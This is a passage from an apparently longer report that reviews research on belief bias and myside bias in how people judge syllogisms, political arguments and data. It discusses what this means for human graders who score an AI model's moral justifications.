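Even if belief left everyone's discrimination unchanged, it would be unclear what belief does change. Believable conclusions might lower a person's cut-off, or they might make all arguments, valid and invalid, feel stronger while the cut-off stays the same. Raising felt strength by one unit lets through exactly the same arguments as lowering the cut-off by one unit, so the standard theory cannot distinguish these possibilities from acceptance rates in a single group of people.

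In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) looked for a design that could show whether belief alters discrimination or only leniency. In their first experiment, 38 students judged 64 syllogisms with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In their second, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. Each argument contained a nonsense word to limit the influence of beliefs about the premises. One valid argument was "No beers are krabbers; some krabbers are drinks; therefore, some drinks are not beers."

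The second experiment showed some students only believable conclusions and others only unbelievable ones. If belief only makes arguments feel stronger, the first group will find all its arguments rather strong, but each group will presumably set its cut-off for accepting an argument in the middle of the range it sees. The two groups should then accept valid arguments at the same rate as each other, and likewise invalid ones. If belief instead affects how much evidence people demand, the groups' acceptance rates should differ.

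Students given believable conclusions accepted 82 per cent of valid and 58 per cent of invalid arguments, while the group given unbelievable conclusions accepted 75 and 34 per cent. The first experiment gave similar figures, with 83 and 56 per cent for believable conclusions and 71 and 37 per cent for unbelievable ones.

Stephens and colleagues then fitted a model in which people first decide whether an argument is valid, then rate their confidence from a noisy memory of how strong it felt. A single-step model can't reproduce the bend in earlier ROCs where the "valid" ratings meet the "invalid" ones. In both experiments, the two-step model fitted the data just as well when it held discrimination equal for believable and unbelievable conclusions, but much worse when it held the cut-off equal. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Belief bias is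 response bias*.

Their test has two weak points. First, it assumes that students set the cut-off to suit the arguments they see, but everyone had practised on four abstract problems, and a student might keep the cut-off that worked for those. Believable arguments would then pass more often simply because they felt stronger. Second, the finding of equal discrimination depends heavily on the model. The simple formula, which assumes equal spreads, gives a d′ of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones in the second experiment, a larger gap than in the 2010 data. Pooling might account for some of this, but the meta-analysis gives little reason to prefer a model with unequal spreads.

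Researchers broadly agree that belief has a large effect on how readily people accept an argument, and that subtracting acceptance rates exaggerates its effect on reasoning. Most would probably also accept that its average effect on discrimination is small. They disagree about whether the effect among more reflective people is large enough to support the older theories, and about whether leniency comes from a lower cut-off for accepting arguments or a stronger impression of their quality. When belief does affect discrimination, people usually discriminate less well between good and bad arguments if the conclusions are believable.

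### What an evaluator can correct

For someone who grades arguments, it matters little whether a congenial conclusion lowers the cut-off or makes the argument seem stronger. Either way, the grader's marks for such arguments are too high, and an evaluator can estimate by how much. The evaluator gives the grader arguments whose validity is already known, some with conclusions the grader accepts and some with conclusions the grader rejects, and calculates H, F, d′ and c for each group. The same calculation works for a model's moral reasoning, as long as someone knows which pieces contain an error.

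Suppose the grader resembles the person in the first table, with a d′ of 1 for both groups and a criterion one unit lower for congenial conclusions. If the grader gave confidence ratings, the evaluator can hold both groups to the same standard by applying a stricter cut-off to the congenial arguments, perhaps passing only those the grader was "very sure" about. If the grader only said "valid" or "invalid", the evaluator can correct the pass rate for a whole batch but can't tell which arguments passed because of leniency. The correction assumes the shift is the same on new arguments as on the test set, which may not hold if the grader cares much more about some topics than others.

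Lost discrimination can't be corrected in this way. In the 2018 reanalysis, the more reflective participants had a d′ of 1.38 on unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 on believable ones. When half the arguments are valid, the best possible cut-off gives about 75 per cent correct answers at the higher d′ and about 68 per cent at the lower. Someone would have to reread the arguments to recover the missing 7 points, because the grader's impressions of valid and invalid arguments overlap more at the lower d′ and the ratings contain nothing else to separate them.

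## How people rate arguments for the side they oppose

Most moral justifications are everyday arguments, like the one about the phone and the mosquito nets, and researchers can't simply apply findings about syllogisms to them. Jonathan Evans, who led the 1983 experiments, and Valerie Thompson studied both kinds of argument in 2012. According to Wolfe and Kurby, they found that the size of a person's belief bias on formal arguments did not predict its size on everyday ones.

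Comparing supporters' ratings with opponents' shows how much raters' opinions affect their ratings, but not how much the quality of the argument does. To measure that as well, researchers can either ask experts to rate the arguments or write some arguments with a deliberate flaw.

### Readers' opinions and expert ratings

In Keith Stanovich and Richard West's Argument Evaluation Test (1997), participants give their opinions on 23 issues and then read short exchanges in which one person makes an argument, another objects, and the first replies. They rate how good the reply is, and the researchers estimate statistically how far these ratings follow those of eight philosophy experts and how far they follow the participants' own opinions. According to Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, opinions predicted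 people's ratings more strongly than the quality of the arguments did. Thompson and Evans found the same pattern.

In 2008, Stanovich and West reported three more experiments with over 1,200 people, on issues including abortion and the legal drinking age. Participants gave higher ratings to arguments that supported their own opinion, much as Čavojová's participants favoured syllogisms for their own side on abortion. Stanovich and West's participants also tended to prefer one-sided arguments to arguments that presented both sides. Stanovich and West treat this preference as a separate bias, since a person can rate a balanced argument lower whatever its conclusion.

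A grader who prefers one-sided arguments would take marks off a justification for admitting that the other side has a point, even if the grader accepted its verdict. Comparing graders who accept the verdict with graders who reject it would not reveal the problem, because both groups would lower the score. This could matter a lot for schemes that reward a model for weighing competing considerations.

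### The effects of quality and opinion compared

Wolfe and Kurby tested whether opinion makes people worse at telling good everyday arguments from bad ones or only more lenient, the same question Dube, Rotello and Heit asked about syllogisms. They surveyed students on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and whether television violence causes real violence. In the first experiment, 40 students with definite views on both topics judged 40 one-sentence arguments. The arguments on each topic were split evenly between the two sides, and half gave a reason that was relevant to the claim. One relevant reason against spanking was that families who spank young children have to spank them just as often later on. One irrelevant reason for thinking that television violence causes real violence was that children often comment on violent programmes while watching them. The students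 had to call an argument "acceptable" if the reason supported the claim and "flawed" if it didn't.

The students told relevant reasons from irrelevant ones better than chance on both sides, and Wolfe and Kurby found no reliable difference in d′ between claims the students accepted and claims they rejected. The criterion did differ, with students being stricter about arguments for claims they rejected. Two more experiments, with 118 and 173 students, gave the same results. The second experiment included students with no firm view, who discriminated no better than the others, so merely having an opinion doesn't seem to impair judgment. However, each student judged only five relevant and five irrelevant reasons for each side of a topic, so the d′ estimates are imprecise and the experiments could have missed a small difference.

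One-sentence arguments are also much shorter than most moral justifications. Deans-Browne and colleagues used 75-word arguments. They asked 152 American adults to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal or that private prisons are badly run. Each participant then rated the quality of one argument on each topic, on a six-point scale. Half of the arguments supported the claim and half opposed it.

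The researchers wrote three versions of each argument. The good version gave strong evidence for its conclusion. The inconsistent version had a point for the opposing side between two points that supported its conclusion. For example, one argument for keeping abortion legal included the claim that abortion encourages people to treat human lives as disposable, placed between a point about the harm to women who are denied abortions and a point about women's bodily autonomy. The authority version relied mainly on an endorsement, such as President Joe Biden's support for abortion rights.

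Participants rated good arguments highest, inconsistent arguments next and appeals to authority lowest. They also gave higher ratings to arguments that agreed with their beliefs. The average rating moved by about a third of a point for each point on the belief scale (0.30 for arguments that supported the claim and 0.35 for arguments against it). The table uses these averages to compare the effects of argument type and agreement with beliefs.

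| Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Good argument and inconsistent argument | 0.79 |
| Inconsistent argument and appeal to authority | 0.66 |
| Good argument and appeal to authority | 1.45 |
| Same argument, readers 2 points apart in belief | 0.65 |
| Same argument, readers 4 points apart in belief | 1.30 |
| Same argument, readers at opposite ends of the scale | 1.95 |

Deans-Browne and colleagues emphasize that the largest effect of belief, 1.95 points, is about a third greater than the largest effect of quality, 1.45. By these figures, a committed opponent would rate a good argument about half a point lower than a committed supporter would rate an appeal to authority for the same conclusion. But the 1.95 applies only to readers at the two extremes. Readers whose opinions are one point either side of neutral would differ by 0.65, which is less than the gap between a good argument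 and an inconsistent one. Belief therefore matters more than quality only among people who feel strongly.

People rated good arguments above bad ones, and the differences between the three kinds of argument were about the same whether readers supported or opposed the side being argued. A grader who rejects a verdict can therefore still put several justifications for it in roughly the right order. But the scores become misleading when a grader compares justifications for opposite verdicts, or when an evaluator compares scores from graders who disagree about the verdict.

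The margin may depend somewhat on the analysis. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, reduced ratings to good or bad and applied signal detection theory. They unexpectedly found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They suggest the two methods may disagree because they rest on different assumptions about how belief and ratings are related.

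### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

An opponent who rates an argument low may honestly doubt a premise. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep the premises the same and change only the conclusion. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann came close to this in the last of three experiments published in *Cognition*. Hedrih (2025) describes the results in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

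In the first experiment, participants again rated claims and then arguments. They rated good arguments above bad ones, but the effect of belief was roughly three times as large as the effect of quality. That ratio is much higher than in the 2024 conference paper, probably in part because the bad arguments were different. Here they included circular arguments and appeals to popularity and tradition as well as appeals to authority, and participants may not have found all of these equally poor. The ratio depends on the particular arguments and the range of opinions in a study, so an evaluator shouldn't expect to find the same one elsewhere.

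The second experiment tested whether stating an opinion first had led participants to think that opinions were supposed to count. Half the participants gave their opinions first and half rated the arguments first, and the order made no apparent difference.

For their third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann recruited nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own politics.

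Doubts about a premise can't easily explain this result, because both versions contained the premise. But participants who think that bodily autonomy outweighs every other consideration may sincerely judge that the mixed evidence favours legal abortion, and so that the argument for legal abortion draws the right conclusion. This could justify preferring one version, but it less easily justifies giving that version a good mark. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the inconsistent arguments made little sense on a careful reading, but that participants rated them above appeals to authority, which were much easier to follow.

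### Fallacies for one's own side

If people are more lenient with arguments they agree with, even very poor arguments should benefit. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, tested this with 1,325 Finns and 50 fallacies (common errors in informal reasoning). The topics were cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, with half of the fallacies on each side. Some attacked opponents personally, some argued in a circle, and others appealed to nature, a lack of evidence or far-fetched consequences. One fallacy was that cannabis should be legal because many people who abuse harder drugs would switch to it. The researchers mixed in 20 strong arguments and asked participants to be objective and think only about how well each claim was justified.

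Participants rated fallacies that supported their own view 2.63 on average and fallacies that opposed it 1.98, on a scale from 1 ("very poorly justified") to 5 ("very well justified"). Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so people generally recognized that the arguments for their own side were weak. The type of fallacy made a larger difference than the side it supported. Personal attacks averaged 1.71 and arguments from far-fetched consequences 2.67, a gap of 0.96, compared with the gap of 0.65 between supporting and opposing fallacies.

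The 0.65 comes from grouping people only as for or against each proposal, so it averages over mild and strong opinions. When Marin and colleagues also used the strength of each person's attitude, attitudes accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in ratings on average.

Their analysis covered only the weak arguments, so it can't show whether people were more lenient with their own side or worse at spotting its errors. A few of the items could also be reasonably defended. Marin and colleagues mention an argument that people don't know the health risks of genetically modified food, and whether that is a bad reason depends on what the reader knows about the research. But such items are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the effect appeared on all five topics and a personal attack is a poor reason whatever the reader knows.

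### From first reading to final rating

Wolfe and Kurby cite earlier work by Voss and colleagues suggesting that reading a claim automatically activates the reader's attitude to it, and then reasons connected with the claim. Readers therefore probably have some material for or against an argument before they assess it.

Studies of how much attention people give to opposing arguments seem to conflict. In two experiments, reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs. Ban and colleagues found the opposite when they showed 57 students at a Chinese college two passages side by side on a screen, one supporting the safety of genetically modified food and one opposing it. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the students spent 35.7 per cent of their viewing time on the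 passage that supported their own view and 29.3 per cent on the other.

The supporting passage was always on the left, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because students who thought the food safe looked more at the left and those who thought it unsafe looked more at the right, as they would if they favoured their own side. Students also returned to their own side's passage more often, about 47 times compared with 37 for the opposing passage. This measure is harder to trust because the average reading time was 109 seconds, which means students returned to one passage or the other every 1.3 seconds. That is hard to reconcile with ordinary reading.

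The different tasks may explain why the two studies disagree. Edwards and Smith's participants had to evaluate arguments, whereas Ban and colleagues' students read at their own pace and did not rate anything. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports both tendencies. People looked for supporting evidence when they could choose the source of the arguments they read, and argued against opposing arguments when they read both sides. A grader who has to score a particular justification is more like Edwards and Smith's participants, and would probably spend longer on a justification for a verdict they reject. However, Wolfe and Kurby cite two experiments with longer arguments in which agreement rarely predicted how long people took or what they remembered.

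When people closely examine arguments or evidence against their beliefs, they tend to look for ways to refute them. Edwards and Smith call this disconfirmation bias. Their participants produced more extensive refutations of arguments they disagreed with, and Edwards and Smith conclude that this is why the participants judged those arguments to be weaker.

Selective refutation can distort a rating even when every objection is fair. Suppose an argument has five real flaws. An opponent who searches for them may find four, while a supporter who sees no need to search notices one. If an evaluator asks the opponent to explain the low mark, the opponent can point to those four flaws. The evaluator would see the bias only if the same person also assessed an equally weak argument for their own side and found far fewer flaws.

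The students in Wolfe and Kurby's experiments were no better at telling good arguments from bad when they rejected the claim, though one might expect extra scrutiny of opposing arguments to help. One-sentence arguments may leave little to examine, or people who want to refute an argument may find fault with good and bad reasons alike.

Researchers also disagree about whether people use careful thought to defend their side or to check arguments against what they already believe. *Reasoning about climate change* compared people's quick, intuitive judgments of arguments with judgments made after more thought. Extra thought brought judgments of arguments against human-caused climate change more into line with people's prior beliefs, but it had no significant effect on judgments of arguments that humans cause climate change. The study found no evidence that uniquely supported the idea that people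 reason to protect their side, since people who simply trust their existing knowledge could produce the same results.

Readers have to fill in what an argument leaves out. "Don't replace the phone, because the money would buy mosquito nets" needs at least one more premise to give its conclusion much support. A sympathetic reader might add that people should sometimes give up small luxuries when the money could prevent serious harm. A hostile reader might assume the argument depends on a sweeping premise, that nobody may ever spend money on themselves while anyone is in need, and reject it because that premise is absurd. Both could assess their own version of the argument fairly and still give very different marks.

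The evidence on why readers might overlook contradictions is mostly indirect. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people add inferences to explain away inconsistencies in a text, and think participants may have overlooked contradictions because the surrounding evidence was strong. If readers explain away contradictions more readily when they like the conclusion, that could be part of the reason left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred their own side's version of the same contradictory text.

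Finally, the reader has to turn an impression of the argument into a rating. Wolfe and Kurby suggest that people apply a lower standard to reasons for claims they believe, accepting a weakly relevant reason that they wouldn't accept for a claim they reject. In Edwards and Smith's account, the reader's objections make the argument itself seem weaker. As with syllogisms, it is hard to tell from ratings alone whether readers applied a lower standard or found the argument stronger.

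An argument that a reader rates low may still change the reader's opinion. The cognitive scientist Seana Coulson and colleagues gave people arguments on social and political topics, sometimes for one side only and sometimes for both. Participants' ratings reflected their existing beliefs, but their opinions did not move further apart afterwards. In *Motivated Skepticism*, however, people's attitudes did become more extreme. It is therefore unclear whether people who rate arguments unfairly learn anything from them.

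### What makes the effect larger

The most consistent predictor of myside bias is how strongly people hold their opinion. In Deans-Browne and colleagues' study, the effect grew steadily with strength of belief, so someone three points from neutral would favour their own side about three times as much as someone one point away. Stanovich and West (2008) also found that the strength and content of people's opinions predicted how much myside bias they showed. Edwards and Smith reported that emotional conviction affected both the size and form of the disconfirmation bias. In *Motivated Skepticism*, attitudes became more extreme, especially among people whose initial opinions were strongest.

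Ban and colleagues found that students with more extreme views showed no more bias than others, either in where they looked or in the arguments they listed afterwards. But 35 of the 57 students had chosen one of the two middle points on a six-point scale, and only three had chosen an end point, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect of strong conviction. Students near the middle still favoured their own side. When asked to list as many arguments as possible for and against their position, no student in the study listed more against it than for it.

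Wolfe and Kurby asked students how important each topic was to them, which is not quite the same as how sure they were of their views. In the first experiment, students who thought spanking an important topic were stricter with claims they rejected, but the pattern did not hold for television violence. It held for neither topic in the second experiment and only for television violence in the third. Importance alone therefore seems a poor guide to which graders will be biased.

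The wording of the argument may matter too. Marin and colleagues found that attitudes explained about 29 per cent of the variation in ratings of fallacies against a proposal, but only 13 per cent for fallacies in favour of one. They suggest that the negative wording made the errors less obvious. If so, opinion has more influence when a flaw is harder to see, which fits the idea that people rarely look for flaws in arguments they agree with.

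The size of the bias also seems to depend on the question people are asked. Koehler (1993) studied scientists who judged research that agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. Agreement affected general judgments, such as the quality of the method or the clarity of the results, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. The effect was also larger among scientists with strong prior beliefs. A similar contrast in grading a moral justification might be between "How good is this argument?" and "Does it consider what the phone's owner would lose?" The second question leaves less room for the grader's opinion of the verdict to affect the answer, although a grader who answers yes must still decide how much that point is worth.

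## What intelligence and thinking style protect against

An evaluator choosing graders needs to know whether intelligent people, or people who try to keep an open mind, judge arguments with less bias. Psychologists have tested both qualities. Their results are confusing unless accuracy and bias are treated separately, because someone can be better than most at telling good arguments from bad and still favour their own side as much as anyone else does.

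### Reasoning ability and syllogisms

An earlier study suggested that people reason better when a problem is hard to read, perhaps because the difficulty makes them concentrate. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, tested this idea with 76 psychology students, who each judged 64 syllogisms under the usual instructions. Half the students read them in a clear black font and half in a small, pale grey script. The students also took a short test of reasoning with visual patterns, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median score.

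Students were less accurate with the pale script (d′ = 0.51) than with the clear font (d′ = 0.92). The differences between the ability groups matter more for choosing graders. The table uses versions of d′ and c that allow valid and invalid arguments to differ in spread.

| Students | d′ | c, believable conclusions | c, unbelievable conclusions | Shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ability | 1.06 | −0.41 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
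| Lower ability | 0.42 | −0.80 | 0.26 | 1.06 |

The abler students discriminated better, and belief moved their criterion less than half as far as it moved the other students'. But belief also seemed to affect their discrimination more. Among abler students who read the clear font, d′ was 1.48 for unbelievable conclusions and 1.00 for believable ones. The other students in that font had a d′ of 0.60 and 0.56, so they had little discrimination to lose. People who solved at least one problem on the Cognitive Reflection Test showed the same pattern. Here, though, it comes from only 16 students, and it disappeared in the pale script.

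Robison and Unsworth measured a different ability, working memory capacity, which is how much a person can hold in mind while working on something else. For example, students had to remember a series of letters while solving sums. The instructions for the syllogisms were more explicit than those Trippas and colleagues used, and told students not to consider whether the conclusion was true. Students with more working memory capacity judged the syllogisms more accurately, with correlations of 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) However, belief affected them just as much. The correlations between capacity and the size of the belief effect were −0.07 for valid and −0.06 for invalid arguments in the first experiment, and 0.04 and −0.13 in the second, none reliably different from zero. Higher scores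 on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did not predict a smaller effect on accuracy either.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. Robison and Unsworth tested more people but gave each of them only four syllogisms of each kind, so their estimates of each student's bias were rough, which pulls correlations towards zero. Trippas and colleagues gave 16 of each kind but tested only 76 people. Older studies don't resolve the conflict. Stanovich and West found in 1998 that more able people showed less belief bias, but Robison and Unsworth point out that they used only syllogisms on which logic and belief conflicted. Good reasoners would do better on those even if their beliefs influenced them as much as anyone else's. A 1999 study by Sá, West and Stanovich avoided this problem by comparing such syllogisms with others, and still found a correlation.

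Resisting belief seems to take mental effort. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, a 2006 study, participants judged arguments while doing a second task that took up some of their attention. The second task made their reasoning worse when belief and logic conflicted, but not when belief pointed to the right answer. Resisting belief could take effort even if people with more working memory don't use the extra capacity to do it.

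### Reasoning ability and everyday arguments

The results for everyday arguments are more consistent, and they give less reason to expect intelligent graders to be fair. In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins found that intelligence was moderately related to how many arguments people could think of on an issue, but much less related to how many they could think of against their own position. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues later asked people to criticize flawed experiments whose conclusions either supported or contradicted their opinions. People with higher verbal ability gave better criticisms in both cases, but they were just as inclined as others to be harsher on the experiments that contradicted their opinions.

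Stanovich and West found much the same in 2007 and 2008. When participants rated arguments about abortion and the drinking age, those with higher cognitive ability favoured their own side as much as the others did, and they liked one-sided arguments just as much. Stanovich and West also looked at 15 beliefs that varied with people's circumstances or habits. For example, smokers were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability half of the sample for any of the 15 beliefs. The evidence from these beliefs is less direct, because participants didn't judge any arguments and people with different habits may have come across different information.

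Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of grading. Some participants read that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that American officials were considering banning it. The others read the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, with German officials considering the ban. The figures were real ones for the Explorer. A ban was supported by 78 per cent of those who read about the German car and 51 per cent of those who read about the American one. The evidence was identical, so participants seem to have applied a different standard to their own country's product. The difference was as large among people above the median in ability as among those below it.

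Stanovich, West and Toplak say that the correlations between ability and myside bias in this research were low, and in several cases literally zero. But most of the participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the whole population does, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. If the correlation in the population is r, and the spread of ability among students is a fraction u of the spread in the population, the correlation among students should be roughly:

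r(students) = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r is −0.30 in the general population and students vary 60 per cent as much in ability, the correlation among students would be about −0.19, assuming that the relation is linear and that the scatter around the line is the same at every level of ability. A study of 76 students could easily miss a correlation of that size, but the three 2008 experiments had over 1,200 participants in total. A narrow range of ability could therefore hide a weak relation, but it probably can't hide a strong one.

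*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of adults outside universities. In the first, 274 American Democrats and Republicans, recruited online, judged whether 80 political headlines were true. Their average age was 40, and their schooling ranged from no high school diploma to a doctorate. Half of the headlines were true, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those that favoured Democrats and those that favoured Republicans. In the second study, 222 people, most of them British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines, which some participants supported and others opposed. Hubeny and colleagues calculated each person's d′, and measured myside bias as the difference between the person's criterion for statements that suited their views and for statements that didn't.

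Participants who scored higher on a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true statements from false ones, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.32. The test's correlations with myside bias were 0.11 and −0.12, and neither was reliably different from zero. The bias scores were fairly reliable, so measurement error is unlikely to have hidden a strong relation. However, judging whether a headline is true differs from judging an argument, because people are right to use what they already know when judging a headline.

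### Whether a warning makes ability useful

Stanovich, West and Toplak think that instructions explain why ability matters more for syllogisms than for everyday arguments. In syllogism experiments, participants are usually told to accept the premises, even one such as "everything people smoke is good for their health". In the abortion experiment, participants graded how well students had reasoned, but nothing told them to set aside their own views on abortion. In the car experiment, each participant saw only one version, so they had no reason to suspect that nationality mattered.

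To resist a belief when judging an argument, people must know that their opinion isn't supposed to count and notice when it is influencing them. Then they must set it aside while they work through the argument, which Stanovich and colleagues call decoupling. Greater cognitive ability helps with decoupling, because reasoning from a premise one thinks is false takes mental effort. But able people who don't notice the need to decouple won't use that ability. On this account, a warning makes people notice that need, and abler people then do better because they are better at decoupling.

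This is plausible, but most of the evidence for it compares different tasks. Syllogisms have a correct answer and are usually about things like cigarettes, whereas everyday arguments often have no agreed rating and are about issues people care about. Either difference could explain why ability matters more in one task than the other, regardless of the instructions. Robison and Unsworth's results also fit the account poorly, because ability did not reduce the effect of belief even though they gave a clear warning. A better test would give everyone the same moral arguments, warn only half of them, and see whether ability predicts bias only in the warned half.

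People who grade a model's justifications would normally get such a warning, so their situation differs somewhat from that of Stanovich and West's participants. The evidence that able people show less bias after a warning is mixed, and almost all of it comes from syllogisms.

### Open-mindedness and years at university

Actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for and weigh reasons against one's own view, sounds like the trait most likely to protect against myside bias. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) describes more than 25 years of work on one version. Its items include "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs", and others cover patience with uncertainty and reflection before deciding.

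People who score high on the questionnaire are better at evaluating arguments, even after researchers control for cognitive ability. They also do better on many reasoning tests and are less superstitious, with correlations between score and superstition of −0.38 to −0.59 in several of Stanovich and Toplak's samples. But Stanovich and Toplak report that the scores do not predict how well people avoid myside bias. They call this a paradox because the questionnaire is more or less about avoiding that bias.

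Hubeny and colleagues expected open-minded people to show less myside bias, partly because they measured the bias in a new way. In their study of political headlines, open-minded people showed slightly more of it, with a correlation of 0.13. When the researchers controlled for political party, the correlation fell to 0.05 and was no longer reliably different from zero. A correlation like the first can arise if members of one party tend to score higher on both measures, even if open-mindedness makes no difference within each party. In the vaccine study, the correlation was −0.12, which is in the expected direction but also not reliably different from zero. Open-mindedness did predict d′ in both studies, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.37.

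None of the other 14 traits in the two studies reliably predicted myside bias either. Intellectual humility, meaning how far people recognize that their beliefs might be wrong, had a correlation of −0.17 with bias in the political study after the researchers controlled for party, but only −0.08 in the vaccine study before any such adjustment.

One possible reason for the weak link between open-mindedness and myside bias is that open-mindedness helps only with weakly held opinions, a suggestion Hubeny and colleagues attribute to other researchers. Another is that people answer the open-mindedness questionnaire with beliefs in mind that differ from the ones being tested. Stanovich and Toplak noticed that items about "beliefs" do not specify which ones. A secular person may agree that beliefs should change with the evidence while thinking of a preference for Pepsi over Coke, whereas a religious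 person may think of God. They use this to explain why religious people score so low on some versions of the questionnaire. The same problem might weaken the link with myside bias, because someone who would gladly change their mind about soft drinks may be unwilling to do so about abortion.

The evidence that education protects against myside bias is slightly better. In 2003, Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against several proposals, including that students should pay the full cost of their university education and that people should be allowed to sell their organs. Students wrote more arguments for their own position than against it, regardless of cognitive ability. But the imbalance was smaller among students in later years of university, even after accounting for age and ability.

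This might mean that university teaches people to think of objections. But the researchers compared different students at one time, so the difference could also arise because students who are worse at this drop out, or because older students have learned what kind of answer an instructor wants. The task also measures the arguments people produce, while a grader mostly has to assess someone else's. Studying logic may not help much either, since the Slovak and Polish participants who had studied it seemed to show more bias on the abortion syllogisms.

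### Whether skill makes bias worse

Some researchers have gone further and argued that skilled reasoners are more biased, because they are better at finding reasons to believe what they want to. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, in which Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues reported an experiment that tested the numeracy of 1,111 people, meaning their ability and inclination to use numbers.

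Participants saw a table of results and had to say what it showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a fictional example of this kind of problem, about cities that did and did not have gun control:

| Cities | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

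The participants do not see the last column. Crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the data favour gun control. A hurried reader may conclude that gun control increases crime, because crime increased in 223 cities with it and only 107 without it, but the table includes more than twice as many cities with gun control as without.

In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw figures like these as results from a trial of a skin cream, and the more numerate did much better. Others saw them as results on a ban on carrying concealed handguns. These participants did worse overall, and liberals and conservatives gave different answers to the same problem. The more numerate were more divided along political lines than the less numerate.

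Kahan and colleagues take this as evidence that people use their numerical skill selectively to protect the views of their political group. The tables were designed so that the obvious shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Participants could accept that answer and stop if it suited their politics. Otherwise they had a reason to look again, but only the numerate could then work out the shares. Skill would therefore help mainly when the right answer was welcome.

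A wider gap between liberals and conservatives does not necessarily mean a stronger bias, though. Suppose a welcome answer helps everybody equally, by half a standard deviation on the scale used in signal detection theory. Less numerate people who solve an unwelcome problem 10 per cent of the time would solve a welcome one about 22 per cent of the time. Numerate people who solve the unwelcome problem 40 per cent of the time would solve the welcome one about 60 per cent of the time. The gap is 20 points for numerate people and 12 for less numerate people, although the bias is the same, because there is less room for a gap when almost everybody gets the answer wrong.

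Most attempts to repeat Kahan and colleagues' result have failed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, lists *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Emil Persson and colleagues, 2021) among several studies that did not find the effects. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 people in Western Europe with a problem about immigration. They say they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", but they found no evidence that numerate people were more polarized, which is the surprising part of the original result.

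Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 people six problems each, on topics that included gun control, climate change and health insurance. Participants did better when the right answer suited their politics, and neither numeracy nor problem difficulty changed this. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the right answer suited their politics. The study was not a perfect test of Kahan and colleagues' explanation, because one of the common shortcuts was mistakenly allowed to lead to the right answer in every problem, so participants had less need to reject a tempting wrong answer.

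*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is the strongest test so far. It used a large probability sample of Americans, selected at random from the population, whereas many of the other studies relied on people who sign up for online surveys. Across five contentious issues, participants were more accurate when the answer suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for what participants already believed about the issue. Numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics.

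*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study that conflicts with the failed replications. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured their own side. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no political bias among 1,114 people who solved similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, so the basic effect does not appear on every topic.

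The claim that skill increases bias therefore has little support, at least for reading numerical data. People often read data more accurately when the result suits their politics, and skilled people seem to do this about as much as everyone else. Skill still makes people more accurate, whether or not the result suits them. The participants in these experiments did not assess moral arguments, though, and it may be easier to find fault with an unwelcome argument than with an unwelcome table, because a table has one right reading.

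Choosing able graders would still help an evaluator, even if their bias is no smaller. In Hubeny and colleagues' political study, the criterion was on average 0.66 lower for headlines that suited a participant's views. Suppose two graders both have this gap, centred on 0, and half of the arguments they see are good. A grader with a d′ of 1 will pass about 61 per cent of the arguments for verdicts they accept and 39 per cent of those for verdicts they reject, a gap of 23 points before rounding. For a grader with a d′ of 2, the rates are about 58 and 42 per cent, a gap of 16 points. The abler grader's opinions decide fewer cases because fewer arguments seem borderline to them. Most of the agreement effect remains, so the evaluator will also need another way to deal with it.

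## What philosophers, scientists and judges show about expertise

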